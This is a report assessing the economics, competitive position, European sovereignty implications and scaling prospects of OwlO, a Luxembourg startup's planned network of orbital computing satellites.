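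Launch prices are also uncertain. *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy BCG, puts the current price at about $1,500 per kg. *Data Centres in Space* (2025), from the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), reports prices of $1,500 to $2,500 per kg on SpaceX's rockets but says that mainly SpaceX's own Starlink satellites benefit from them. Other customers pay $8,000 to $15,000 per kg on average to reach low Earth orbit. For Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, ESPI cites a European Space Agency official's estimate of €3,700 to €4,700 per kg.

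| Launch price per kg | Basis | Launch cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Google's threshold for Suncatcher | $0.46 |
| $1,500 | Current price according to Elbert and colleagues | $3.42 |
| about $3,400 | Public price of a whole Falcon 9, as implied by *Orbital Data Centers* | $7.76 |
| €3,700–4,700 | Ariane 6 estimate cited by ESPI | €8.45–10.73 |
| $6,000 | Example price for an OwlO node | $13.70 |
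| $8,000–15,000 | What outside customers pay, according to ESPI | $18.26–34.25 |

American data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt of computing, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. That is 6.5 to 34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a range that also covers most industrial electricity prices in Europe. At $6,000 per kg, launch alone would cost OwlO at least 40 times as much as electricity costs a data center on the ground. Even at $200 per kg, launch would cost more than the most expensive power in that range.

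This comparison slightly favors the ground, because it leaves out the building, grid connection and cooling plant that a satellite also replaces. *Orbital Data Centers* puts these at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Writing them off over only five years would add 23 to 91 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost on the ground. The total would still be no more than about $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the launch cost at today's prices.

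### The satellite, its operators and idle time

OwlO also has to pay for the satellite. The network of 50 imaging satellites with onboard AI that Amir described is a rough guide to the price. Jewett (2026), in *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation*, reports that the two companies and their partners are investing $1 billion in it, or $20 million per satellite, which presumably also covers launches, cameras and software. The table uses $10 million for an OwlO node with its computers, half the price per satellite in that network, and $1 million a year for operations. Both figures are guesses, and OwlO's first few nodes could easily cost more.

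| | Cost over five years | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Launch (1,000 kg at $6,000) | $6 million | $13.70 |
| Satellite and computers | $10 million | $22.83 |
| Operations | $5 million | $11.42 |
| Total, computers always busy | $21 million | $47.95 |
| Total, computers busy half the time | $21 million | $95.89 |

If the launch price fell to $200 per kg, the total cost would fall by only 28%, from $21 million to $15.2 million. OwlO would therefore gain more from cheaper satellites than from cheaper launches.

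Idle time is more expensive in orbit than on the ground. A data center on Earth spends less on electricity when its computers are idle, but OwlO would have paid for its power supply before running its first job. Analysys Mason (2026) notes that revenue from orbital data centers depends on how much capacity customers use, not on how many satellites a company announces.

Failures raise the cost further. *Orbital Data Centers* multiplies the cost of computing by a lifetime penalty:

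penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the yearly risk of losing a satellite and T is the planned lifetime in years. For a five-year life, the penalty is 1.27 at a 10% yearly risk and 1.58 at a 20% risk. The 10% risk would raise the cost of a node that is busy half the time from $96 to about $122 per kilowatt-hour.

### What the published studies found

The best-known launch-price threshold, $200 per kg, comes from Google. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that at this price, launching a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini would cost about $810 per kilowatt of power a year, which is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centers spend on electricity each year. At $3,600 per kg, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt a year. OwlO's assumed node weighs much more per kilowatt, so launching it would cost $4,000 per kilowatt a year even at $200 per kg.

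The team expects the price to reach $200 by about 2035 if it keeps falling by 20% each time the total weight launched doubles. This would take around 180 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket. With 70% fewer launches, the price would fall only to about $300. The analysis covers only launch, and the team says it isn't a full economic study. OwlO wants its first ten nodes in orbit about five years before the price is expected to reach $200.

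*Orbital Data Centers* sets a stricter test for satellites that compete with data centers on the ground:

(launch price + building price) × weight per kilowatt + links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kilowatt

OwlO is right not to promise ground prices. To match them, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt could cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kg to build and launch, even if links and operations were free. This excludes the chips, which are needed both in orbit and on the ground. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. For a satellite weighing 100 kg per kilowatt, the limit would be $100 to $400 per kg.

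Three other studies estimate total costs, including chips. The ratios for ESPI come from its cost formulas, applied to five years of operation.

| Study | Design | Launch price per kg | Cost relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPI | 6,700 satellites of 150 kW | $114 | 2.7 times |
| ESPI | 96 large units of about 10 MW | $114 | 1.2 times |
| Filotico and colleagues | 10,000 satellites of 100 kW | $1,000 | 2.7 times ($46 billion against $17 billion over five years) |
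| Elbert and colleagues | Tens of thousands of satellites | about $1,500 | 2.5 to 3 times over 20 years |

Three of the four ratios are close to 2.7, partly by coincidence. ESPI's model, developed by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, assumes very cheap launches but a chip life of only two years in orbit. Filotico and colleagues assume a five-year life and satellites cheaper than any in today's largest constellations. If ESPI had used a current launch price, its ratio would have been much worse.

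ESPI also gives the price of electricity on the ground as $0.010 per kilowatt-hour, which may be a misprint for $0.10. If the model used the lower price, correcting it would add about $0.9 million per megawatt to the ground center's yearly running cost of $9 million. Both orbital designs would still be more expensive.

The forecasts are more favorable. Elbert and colleagues expect orbital computing to cost about 1.5 times as much as computing on the ground within a decade if launch costs fall by 67%, satellites become half as heavy and only 10% of them fail. If 30% fail, the ratio would be 1.8. In their most optimistic case, with larger satellites and a fully successful Starship, it would be 1.1.

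Several of these authors have something to gain from orbital data centers. Google is developing the system that its team analyzed. Filotico and colleagues work for Novaspace, which sells advice to the space industry, and BCG advises technology and aerospace companies. ESPI paid for its own study but recommends a European program to develop the technology. *Orbital Data Centers* comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which doesn't sell computing. The two consultancies could expect more business from a boom but still found orbit two and a half to three times as expensive, which is reassuring.

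All of these calculations concern computing for users on Earth, which OwlO doesn't plan to sell. Filotico and colleagues think that small systems for defense and Earth observation could pay off "way before" large AI data centers do, but they give no calculation for them. *Deep Tech to Space* leaves a full comparison of costs and revenues to future work. For now, any estimate of the economics of a node like OwlO's has to rely on assumptions.

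### The cost of a gigabyte

OwlO compares its service with the cost of moving data, so its cost per gigabyte is more useful than its cost per kilowatt-hour. The example node costs $4.2 million a year. If its 2.5-gigabit laser terminal received the maximum of 27 terabytes a day, each gigabyte would cost about 43 cents to receive and process. If the terminal were busy half the time, each gigabyte would cost 85 cents.

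A ground station that receives 1 gigabit per second takes in 7.5 gigabytes a minute. It would match the cost of the fully used node at about $3.20 per minute of contact, and that of the half-used node at $6.40. Commercial stations have generally charged from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars a minute, depending on the link and the contract. OwlO could therefore compete on price with ordinary radio stations if it kept its nodes busy. This is the best evidence for OwlO's argument, although it rests on a guess about the satellite's price.

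The saving disappears if the customer also wants the original images. *StarMind* warns that jobs which need all the raw data on the ground may gain little from processing in orbit. The customer would then pay OwlO for the quick answer and also pay a ground station to receive the images.

OwlO's talk of exabytes is harder to support. The industry as a whole could collect an exabyte in a year, since that would take about 550 satellites producing 5 terabytes a day each. ESPI counts about 1,000 active remote sensing satellites and cites a forecast of more than 5,400 launches between 2024 and 2033. But ten nodes with one 2.5-gigabit terminal each would need about ten years to receive that much data. With the 10-gigabit links that Axiom Space has described for the Kepler and Skyloom relay networks, they would need two and a half years, and the cost per gigabyte would fall to about 11 cents.

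### A computer on the customer's own satellite

Onboard processing is probably OwlO's toughest competitor, because it needs no second satellite and no laser link. Ubotica, whose computer flies on CogniSAT-6, has put more than 30 Earth observation models on satellites, according to *Orbital AI pioneer Ubotica raises $11 million to scale real-time maritime intelligence*, a company announcement on an ESA website. The $11 million Ubotica raised is about half the cost of one example node.

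A small computer on the satellite can do much of this work. A satellite that collects 5 terabytes a day produces an average of about 58 megabytes per second. Processing that data with the type of image-recognition network considered earlier takes about 21 trillion calculations per second. The better Nvidia Jetson modules are rated for that speed and draw a few tens of watts. *OrbitChain* lists Jetsons among the computers that recent satellites carry. Real programs rarely reach the rated speed, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* notes that onboard AI competes with the camera and the radio for the satellite's resources. Even so, an operator that only wants to find ships has little reason to send its images to OwlO.

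A shared node has the advantage when a model is too big for a satellite's onboard computer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 70 gigabytes of memory, more than most onboard computers have. A node could store one copy of the model and run it for every customer. *OrbitChain* notes that most existing systems use the onboard computer to prepare data and leave complex analysis to the ground, which causes long delays. OwlO could do that analysis sooner by running it in orbit.

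The node could also combine data from several satellites, such as a radar image from one operator and a photograph from another. It is worth paying for when the model needs to process both raw images together, perhaps to recognize a vessel that neither image shows clearly. Otherwise, each satellite can often process its own image and send down a short list of ships, and a computer on the ground can quickly merge the lists.

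Most older satellites with weak computers could not use OwlO's service because they lack the necessary laser terminal. The remaining potential customers are satellites that launch with a compatible terminal and later need more computing power than their chips can provide. An operator might deliberately accept that shortfall, since OwlO could replace its nodes more often than the operator replaces its cameras.

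### Relays and direct lasers

A relay satellite passes the raw image to the ground, where computing is far cheaper. At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-gigabyte image reaches the relay in less than two seconds. A data center chip could then run a ship-detection network on it in a few seconds, at negligible cost. For one urgent image, a relay can be about as fast as an orbital node, and the analyst gets the whole image.

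However, the relay has to get the data through the atmosphere. Many customers share a limited link if it uses radio, and clouds may block the link if it uses a laser. A node has to send down only a list of ships, so it should do better than the relay when many satellites produce large images at once. Relay companies seldom publish a price per gigabyte, but if one charged much less than the node's 43 to 85 cents, OwlO would have to rely on jobs where the relay's link to the ground was full.

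A satellite can also send data directly to the ground by laser. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a NASA mission that reached 200 gigabits per second this way in 2023. At half that speed, a satellite would send 6 terabytes in one 8-minute pass, more than the earlier example satellite collects in a day. *Marble Imaging, Reflex Aerospace and Odysseus Space Partner* (Faleti, 2026) describes a test of laser communications on a high-resolution imaging satellite due to launch in early 2027.

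Clouds make laser links expensive, because they require ground sites in several places with different weather. If each site is clear half the time and the weather at each is independent, four sites give a 94% chance that at least one is clear, and seven give 99%. *Orbital Data Centers* estimates that each site would cost $5 million to $50 million, so seven would cost $35 million to $350 million, plus 5 to 15% of that per year to run. Ten of the example orbital nodes would cost $210 million over five years. The laser sites seem like the better investment for customers who want all their data and can wait a few hours. They wouldn't help much with fire alerts, because the satellite would still have to fly over a clear site before it could send one.

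### More ground stations, or fewer images

Operators can also rent more antennas. *The Space above the Sky* (2025) proposes software that pools ground stations and data centers from several companies and chooses the best combination for each satellite. In experiments, it cut costs by up to 63% and the average delay by up to 95% compared with other methods. These are best-case results, but they show that the ground system can improve without new satellites. A 95% cut would reduce a ten-hour delay to half an hour, which is soon enough for a flood map or a crop survey but possibly too late for a small fire.

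Ground stations also work with satellites already in orbit, an advantage OwlO can't match. But they serve satellites poorly over the open ocean and in regions where no company can build or license an antenna. An orbital node with a good relay could serve a satellite there immediately.

Discarding useless images is the cheapest option. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so even a simple cloud filter could halve what a camera satellite has to send. The example satellite would still have 2.5 terabytes to send each day and a downlink that can carry only 480 gigabytes, so it would also have to compress its images about fivefold. *OrbitChain* describes other methods that reduce the data further, by sending only what has changed since an earlier image or by sending a coarse image that software sharpens on the ground. Cloud filters don't help radar satellites, which see through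 clouds, or customers who need an image that the filter has deleted.

Operators can also combine these options. *Edge Intelligence for Satellite-based Earth Observation* (2026) describes a network much like OwlO's, in which imaging satellites send pictures to separate computing satellites. Work that those satellites can't finish in time goes to the ground. An operator might similarly filter out clouds on board, use OwlO for a few urgent jobs and send everything else to a ground station overnight. That would be sensible for the operator but would leave OwlO with only a small share of the data.

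### When a customer would pay

OwlO is worth using when getting the answer sooner is worth more to the customer than the extra price. Suppose OwlO charged $100 to check an image for ships. If a relay and a ground data center could do it for $20 but took five minutes longer, saving those five minutes would have to be worth more than $80. If the only alternative was a three-hour wait for a ground station that charged $5, the customer would be paying an extra $95 to get the answer three hours sooner. A coast guard following a smuggler might gladly pay that, but an insurer checking last week's hail damage would not.

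OwlO would also need many such customers. At $100 an image, one node would have to process about 115 images a day to earn its $4.2 million a year, and ten nodes would need about 1,150. At $1,000 an image, each node would need only 12 a day, but few civilian jobs are worth that much. Emergencies are also irregular, so a node might be idle for most of a quiet week and then receive more images of a flood than its laser terminal can handle.

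Governments could solve this problem by paying a fixed yearly fee for guaranteed access, much as a town pays for a fire station. Ten example nodes would cost $42 million a year, which a few defense ministries could share without much difficulty. Filotico and colleagues consider defense one of the clearest early markets because its customers are more willing to pay. An industry expert whom ESPI interviewed thought computing in space could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars even if launch prices never fell. *The Case for In Orbit Compute* (2025), a summary of an industry event, forecasts a market of $3.8 billion by 2035, led by defense and government demand, or more than $20 billion if launch prices fall below $200 per kg. These estimates come from people close to the industry, but even the smallest would leave room for a company of OwlO's size.

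The most promising customers are operators that launch new satellites with compatible laser terminals, have urgent jobs too complex for their onboard computers, and don't need every raw image immediately. They have to plan several years ahead, so they need to know the price early. DPhi, a company that offers shared computing in orbit, has published its prices, according to Payload. If OwlO did the same, operators designing satellites for 2030 could work out whether a laser terminal would pay for itself.

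## Would it make Europe less dependent on foreign technology?

OwlO could give Europe control over a small and useful computing service, but it would barely change Europe's overall dependence on American technology. The nodes would probably run on American chips, and the company hasn't disclosed its owners, its rockets or its ground stations. The customers most likely to pay extra for a European service, such as defense ministries, would care most about these details.

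EU Space describes the aim as processing data "within a European framework, using European infrastructure, and subject to European governance". A service can meet one of these conditions without meeting all of them.

### Layer by layer

The table divides OwlO's planned service into seven layers. What it gives as OwlO's disclosures comes from ServerNews.

| Layer | What OwlO has disclosed | European options | Possible dependence on the United States |
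|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A Luxembourg startup; no owners or investors named | European investors, EU and national funds | Unknown until OwlO names its investors |
| Chips | Computers from Edge Aerospace; no chip named | Axelera AI (Netherlands), SiPearl (France) | Nvidia and AMD lead the market, under US export controls |
| Satellite | A memorandum with Thales Alenia Space | Thales Alenia Space, Airbus, Aerospacelab (Belgium) | Some components |
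| Launch | Nothing | Ariane 6, Vega C | SpaceX flies far more often |
| Ground stations | Nothing | KSAT (Norway), SSC (Sweden), Leaf Space (Italy) | Amazon also rents out stations |
| Software | Nothing | Unibap (Sweden), Thales Alenia Space's Luxembourg branch | AI chips usually need software from their makers |
| Law | A base in Luxembourg | A Luxembourg license, EU law | US orders can reach suppliers with American ties |

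Once a satellite is in orbit, it mostly stops depending on foreign chips and rockets. A government that refused to sell more of them could not take the satellite back, and a network of ten satellites that each last five years would lose only about two a year. Ground stations, software updates and legal orders are a more immediate worry, because a foreign company or court could use them to interrupt a running service or access its data.

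Ownership also affects who can fund the company. The European Defence Fund generally doesn't fund companies controlled by non-European investors unless the company's home government vouches for safeguards. Until OwlO names its investors, outsiders can't tell whether it would qualify.

Chips are the hardest part to replace with European technology. American companies design most of the chips that run AI in data centers, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. A European design might be enough for simple jobs. Axelera AI rates its Metis chip at 214 trillion low-precision calculations per second, while a ship detector processing all the data from a 2.5-gigabit-per-second laser link would need about 113 trillion, though in practice a node might need several chips. But TSMC also makes Metis, and the chip has far less memory than Nvidia's data center chips, which is a problem for the large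 shared models that would set OwlO apart from an onboard computer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted ten EU members, but not Luxembourg. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. OwlO's first ten nodes probably wouldn't have been affected, because they would need perhaps 250 to 400 chips, and the rule let a buyer order the equivalent of about 1,700 top Nvidia chips without a license. A network of tens of megawatts would have needed far more. OwlO could protect itself against a future rule by buying chips early. At around $30,000 each, 400 chips would cost $12 million, but they would become outdated in storage.

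OwlO's supplier, Edge Aerospace, does most of its commercial business in the United States. Anything it builds there would come under US export rules, even if the customer were in Luxembourg.

Europe is in a much better position to build the satellites. Telecompaper's *Aerospacelab, Thales Alenia Space confirm major Iris2 awards* reports that Thales Alenia Space will supply government payloads for 330 low-orbit satellites of IRIS², the EU's planned secure communications network. Aerospacelab will build the platforms (the satellites without their payloads) for 264 of them. An order for ten OwlO nodes is tiny compared with this, so the industry should be able to fill it but could also easily put it off. Aerospacelab could be an alternative supplier. According to Telecompaper's *Aerospacelab signs MoU with Loft Orbital on high-power satellite platforms*, it is exploring high-power platforms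 with an American partner, starting with a few.

A European launch would also be affordable. At the €3,700 to €4,700 per kg that ESPI cites for Ariane 6, launching ten one-ton nodes would cost about $9 million to $20 million more than at the public Falcon 9 price, if both rockets flew full. That is 4 to 10% of the $210 million five-year cost of ten example nodes. OwlO may find it harder to book enough room on Ariane 6 than to pay for it. STOA (2026), the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, notes that ESA hopes to reach €280 per kg with a new super-heavy rocket, but OwlO can't count on that rocket for 2030.

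European companies also have some experience with the software. In one project, ESA invited outside developers to run programs on a spacecraft from Italy's D-Orbit, which carried a computer from Sweden's Unibap and a Finnish sensor. ESA's *Unibap SpaceCloud Framework* describes software that lets operators install and manage applications on satellites much as they would in a cloud on the ground. However, the Unibap computer used a processor from the American company AMD.

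### Whose law governs data on a satellite?

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it flies, so a node registered in Luxembourg would remain under Luxembourg's jurisdiction even while passing over Texas. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Luxembourg would therefore have to authorize OwlO and keep supervising it, as set out in the country's law of 15 December 2020. Launching from Florida wouldn't change the node's registration, but it would make the United States jointly liable for any damage the node caused.

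Most data laws apply to the company that holds the data, so jurisdiction over the satellite doesn't settle who can demand it. The GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, applies to a company established in the EU wherever it processes the data, including in orbit. But pictures of ships are rarely personal data, so security rules may matter more to OwlO. German law, for example, restricts who may receive the most detailed images from German satellites, so a German operator might need permission to send them to a node.

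OwlO could also come under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 if an American company controlled it or if it did enough business in the United States. Under the act, US authorities with a warrant can require a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Storing data in orbit gives no more protection from such an order than storing it in Frankfurt.

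Suppose a node on Luxembourg's register sends an alert to the French coast guard through an Amazon ground station in Ireland. Luxembourg has jurisdiction over the node, Irish law applies at the station, and an American court could order Amazon to hand over anything it had stored. If OwlO encrypts the alert and only the coast guard has the key, Amazon would have no readable copy to hand over.

Encryption is less useful on the node itself, because the computer normally has to decrypt an image before it can detect ships. Anyone able to log in to the node or change its software could in principle read the images. A customer has reason to ask who has that access and from which country, since this may matter more than the country where the satellite is registered.

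A Luxembourg license also doesn't include a promise to protect the satellite. On 17 November 2026, a few days after OwlO's debut, the government told Sven Clement, a member of parliament, that it would decide case by case how to help an operator if another state threatened its satellite. The 2020 law has no specific arrangement for this, according to Paperjam's *Le Luxembourg aiderait ses opérateurs spatiaux au cas par cas*. The risk may grow if satellites take on more important work. Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit*, a commentary from September 2026, warns that orbital computing turns space into "a contested layer of infrastructure". A foreign defense ministry might want a firmer commitment before relying on a Luxembourg satellite in a crisis.

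### From ASCEND to small demonstrators

European policy started with a far larger idea than OwlO's. Thales Alenia Space led an EU-funded study of it, ASCEND (Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emission and Data sovereignty), from January 2023 to April 2024. The partners included Airbus, the rocket maker ArianeGroup, the German space agency DLR and the telecoms company Orange, but also an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

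The team designed large modules for an orbit at about 1,400 km, with robots to assemble them and lasers to carry the data. At about that height, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit no longer passes through the Earth's shadow, which may be why the team chose it. TechSpot reports a target of 13 modules totaling 10 megawatts in 2036, growing to 1,300 modules and a gigawatt by 2050. Each module would have the power of about 77 OwlO nodes. Fudzilla's *Europe is considering moving server farms to space* gives each module's surface area as 6,300 square meters. That size is believable because the per-megawatt figures in *Orbital Data Centers* work out to almost exactly that much solar array and radiator.

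The schedule also included a proof of concept in 2031, five years before the first full data center, according to Orange's *Lower emissions and reinforced digital sovereignty*. OwlO wants more than ten satellites working a year before that.

Thales Alenia Space (2024) found that the system was technically feasible and that the data centers would need no cooling water, and projected a return of several billion euros by 2050. Lower carbon emissions were half the reason for the project, but the study found that the data centers would cut emissions significantly only if Europe developed a rocket that emitted a tenth as much over its whole life as current rockets do. No such rocket exists.

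There are other reasons to be careful with these results. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the study's goal as "to demonstrate" that orbital data centers would substantially lower computing's carbon footprint, which is different from testing whether they would. Several of the study's partners would also build the satellites and rockets. In ESPI's later cost model, orbit was still more expensive than the ground, even assuming very cheap launches.

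The number of launches is another difficulty. Each module would fill one rocket, so going from 13 modules in 2036 to 1,300 in 2050 would take about 92 launches a year, before any replacements. STOA counts around 300 launches worldwide in 2025. The finished system would still be small compared with Europe's needs. Thales Alenia Space estimates the data center market at 23 gigawatts by 2030, so ASCEND's one gigawatt in 2050 would be about 4% of that.

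The mood was more cautious at the Brussels workshop on 13 May 2026. Zuzana Mazanova, who heads the European Commission's unit for the space single market, opened it by asking which problems are best solved in orbit and which on the ground. According to EU Space, the speakers put full deployment decades away and wanted small demonstrators first. They saw gaps in nearly everything such a system needs, including electronics, cooling, software and cybersecurity, and the business models were largely unproven.

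They still wanted Europe to start coordinating now. Keith Sequeira of the European Innovation Council, which invests public money in startups, said the EU had too often waited to see what others did and then had to catch up. Space does not appear to be the council's first priority. Since 2021 it has put €300 million into space technologies, the smallest amount among the six areas EU Space lists, compared with €850 million for quantum technology and semiconductors.

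Six months earlier, ESPI had called for more ambition, warning that Europe had to draw up a large-scale strategy quickly or risk leaving the field to competitors, according to ISS Tracker's *Think tank urges Europe to scale up space-based data center efforts*. At that point, about €70 million of private money had gone into such ventures worldwide. Starcloud alone has since raised roughly three times as much in one round, so the warning about speed looks more justified now. That doesn't mean Europe should copy the large American designs. A demonstrator of a few nodes would test whether European customers want the service at all, and OwlO's plan is about the right size for that.

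### The other European projects

At least three other projects in orbital computing have a European base, and all of them involve partners from outside Europe.

| Project | Led by | Purpose | Size | Dates | Role of non-European partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OwlO Cloud | OwlO (Luxembourg), owners undisclosed | Fast processing of other satellites' data | More than ten nodes of about 10 kW | By 2030 | None announced, but Edge also has a US base |
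| Thales Alenia Space and Cisco | A French-Italian joint venture and an American company | General computing in orbit, connected to networks on Earth | No figure announced | Announced 2 December 2026; first capability by 2030, full operation in the early 2030s | Cisco provides networking and security |
| Space Cloud | ReOrbit (Finland) | Separate clouds for national security and commerce | Two networks | Announced 5 February 2026 | Google Cloud gives technical advice |
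| AI constellation | A consortium anchored in France, including Loft Orbital and Marlan Space | Earth observation, with a choice of AI models in orbit | 50 satellites, $1 billion | Reported September 2026 | The United Arab Emirates provides the financing |

ReOrbit makes the strongest claim to sovereignty for its Space Cloud, even though Google is involved. Via Satellite's *ReOrbit Partners With Google Cloud for Space Data Network* (2026) describes computing satellites with laser links and one network reserved for national security data. ReOrbit says it would own and operate that network and keep it "air-gapped", or physically cut off from other networks. Google is helping to design the management software, which follows the principles Google uses in its own data centers.

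If Google only gives advice, it would have no customer data to hand over under the CLOUD Act. That would change if Google later ran part of the system. ReOrbit has been more open than OwlO about its funding. Advanced Television names ReOrbit's investors, led by the Finnish firm Springvest and including the pension insurers Varma and Elo.

The Emirati-funded project is European mainly because it is based in Europe. According to Amir, its users could choose among open-source AI models in a shared store and run them on data from the satellites' sensors. That would reduce dependence on any one American AI company. But a European government that relied on the network would then depend on its Emirati funders and on Loft Orbital, one of the project's main companies, which is American.

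Cisco's role with Thales Alenia Space looks larger than Google's with ReOrbit. Evertiq's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space to design Europe’s orbital computing infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partners call their plan Europe's first secure and resilient space computing infrastructure and want it to serve "any use case across any industry". They intend to run the satellites and the networks on Earth as one system, including its security and controls, and Cisco has expertise in much of that. An American company that supplies routers can't automatically see the data that pass through them. But if Cisco also managed the network, customers with secrets would need to know what it could see and change, and whether Europeans could keep the system running without it.

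Thales Alenia Space, OwlO's intended satellite builder, could become its competitor through a project with Cisco. NeoTeo's *Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan orbital computing* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Thales Alenia Space wants a first capability in orbit by 2030, the year OwlO plans to start its own service. Thales Alenia Space is talking to cloud providers and also to the satellite operators and defense ministries that OwlO hopes to win as customers.

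OwlO has no published role in the Cisco project, whose announcement came less than three weeks after OwlO's own and doesn't mention OwlO. It may still be able to join, because Cisco and Thales Alenia Space are looking for industrial and institutional partners to run the system in the long term, according to ICTjournal's *Cisco et Thales Alenia Space veulent à leur tour traiter les données* (2026). OwlO could apply to operate some of the satellites, or its nodes could serve as the early demonstration. Thales Alenia Space might equally decide that it doesn't need a startup between itself and its customers, and OwlO's memorandum probably gives it little protection against that.

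### Is European control worth the premium?

The best argument for paying extra is what happened to Ukraine in March 2025. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and during that time it also suspended the country's access to commercial satellite images through an American government system, although Ukraine had not broken any contract. A European government that depends on an American service for images or alerts has to consider that it could lose access in the same way, possibly during a crisis.

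Small capacity matters little for this purpose. An armed force or a civil protection agency may need only a few dozen urgent images a day, and ten nodes could handle far more than that. If seven governments split the example network's annual cost of $42 million equally, each would pay $6 million. They would be buying the service as insurance, so its price wouldn't have to match that of an American one.

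Ukraine lost access to satellite images, which OwlO's computing nodes could not replace because they don't take images. OwlO's service would protect a European customer only if the imaging satellites, the laser links and the route to the ground were also under European control. Governments with their own radar or camera satellites, such as Germany, France and Italy, could benefit soonest if their next satellites carried compatible terminals. Countries that buy American images should give European imaging satellites priority over orbital computing.

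The argument for spending the money on the ground is strongest if the goal is independence in computing generally. At $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, the $210 million for ten nodes would pay for buildings, power supplies and cooling for 5 to 21 megawatts on Earth, compared with 0.1 megawatts in orbit. Chips and electricity would cost extra, but the gap is so large that they hardly affect the comparison. Europe also depends on foreign companies mostly for computing on the ground, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of its cloud market in 2025.

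Luxembourg has two examples of what such spending can buy. In January 2025 the Luxembourg government (2025) signed a partnership for a "disconnected" cloud with Clarence, a venture of the state-owned data center company LuxConnect and the telecoms company Proximus Luxembourg. Clarence uses Google software that works without a connection to Google. DCD's *OVH and Luxembourg Post to launch sovereign cloud offering* describes a second cloud, which a subsidiary of the Luxembourg post office runs in its own buildings with hardware and software from the French company OVHcloud.

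Europe can also keep satellite data in its own systems on the ground. Kaye reports in *Europe tightens grip on strategic space data* that the Italian companies Planetek and Cubbit are building a cloud for Earth observation data, spread over several sites, because of worries about relying on American providers. Their cloud would protect a country's whole archive of images, while OwlO's nodes would mostly handle the few urgent ones.

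None of these cloud services can shorten the wait for a satellite to reach a ground station. European relay satellites could, and a government that had them would need OwlO mainly when heavy data traffic or cloud cover delayed the relay's link to the ground. That use is narrow, but a few nodes could matter a great deal during a large flood or a military attack.

A ministry that wanted this backup could fund it on the condition that OwlO disclose its owners, keep the control room and encryption keys in Europe, and show that the nodes would keep working if every American supplier stopped cooperating. OwlO could meet most of those terms even with Nvidia chips on board, as long as it had spares and could maintain the software itself. The terms would be much cheaper to meet before the first node is designed than after it is in orbit.

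## Can the company grow from about ten satellites to megawatts?

OwlO could reach a megawatt during the 2030s if it raised about two billion dollars, but its own figures rule out a megawatt by 2030. Ten 10-kilowatt nodes total 100 kilowatts, so a megawatt would take 100 nodes. OwlO forecasts that the market will need tens of megawatts by 2035. If that means 30 megawatts, supplying all of it would take 3,000 nodes.

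The table uses the example node from the cost estimates, which weighs one ton and costs $21 million over a five-year life. It assumes launches on Ariane 64, the larger version of Europe's Ariane 6 rocket. Ariane 64 can carry nearly 22 tons, according to *Ariane 6 für weitere Starts gebucht* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de.

| Capacity | Nodes | Cost over five years | Ariane 64 launches, by weight alone | Replacements per year |
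|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (OwlO's plan for 2030) | 10 | $210 million | 1 | 2 |
| 1 MW | 100 | $2.1 billion | 5 | 20 |
| 30 MW | 3,000 | $63 billion | about 140 | 600 |

The real number of launches would be higher, because the satellites also have to fit inside the rocket's nose, and a rocket carries less to a polar orbit.

### What "megawatt scale" can mean

OwlO's offer of megawatt-scale computing from 2030 makes sense only if the service starts that year and megawatt scale is an ambition for later. Even if "more than ten" nodes meant 20, they would supply only a fifth of a megawatt.

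The fastest way to reach megawatts would be to build larger satellites. isstracker.pl's *Orbital raises $5 million to join orbital data center race* reports that the startup Orbital is aiming for 100 kilowatts in one satellite and Starcloud is designing a three-ton satellite of about 200 kilowatts. Five of Starcloud's satellites would provide a megawatt and weigh 15 tons, light enough for one Ariane 64. But Starcloud has yet to fly one, and the design allows only 15 kg per kilowatt, compared with about 21 kg for a Starlink v2 mini. OwlO would also need computers much larger than the multi-kilowatt systems Edge Aerospace is developing.

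Adding more small nodes would be slower than building larger ones but would improve coverage. About 15 nodes can form a closed ring at 600 km, so 100 could form six rings and put a node within range of customers in many more orbits. Ten larger nodes would reach no more customers than ten small ones. Coverage may matter more than total power, since the laser links would probably limit OwlO before its computers did.

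OwlO could also rent capacity on other operators' satellites, much as Axiom put its nodes on Kepler's. That would save a lot of money, but a customer who wanted European control would then have to check each operator's owners and suppliers. One possible source of capacity is the European system that Thales Alenia Space is planning with Cisco, which *Thales Alenia Space and Cisco Team on European Orbital Data Center System* (SatNews, 2026) describes.

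Better chips would let OwlO process more images without using more power. If chips double their work per watt every two and a half years, 25 nodes built in 2035 could do as much as 100 built in 2030. Customers pay for processed images rather than power, so a fourfold increase in output could be valuable to OwlO even if its satellites still used far less than a megawatt.

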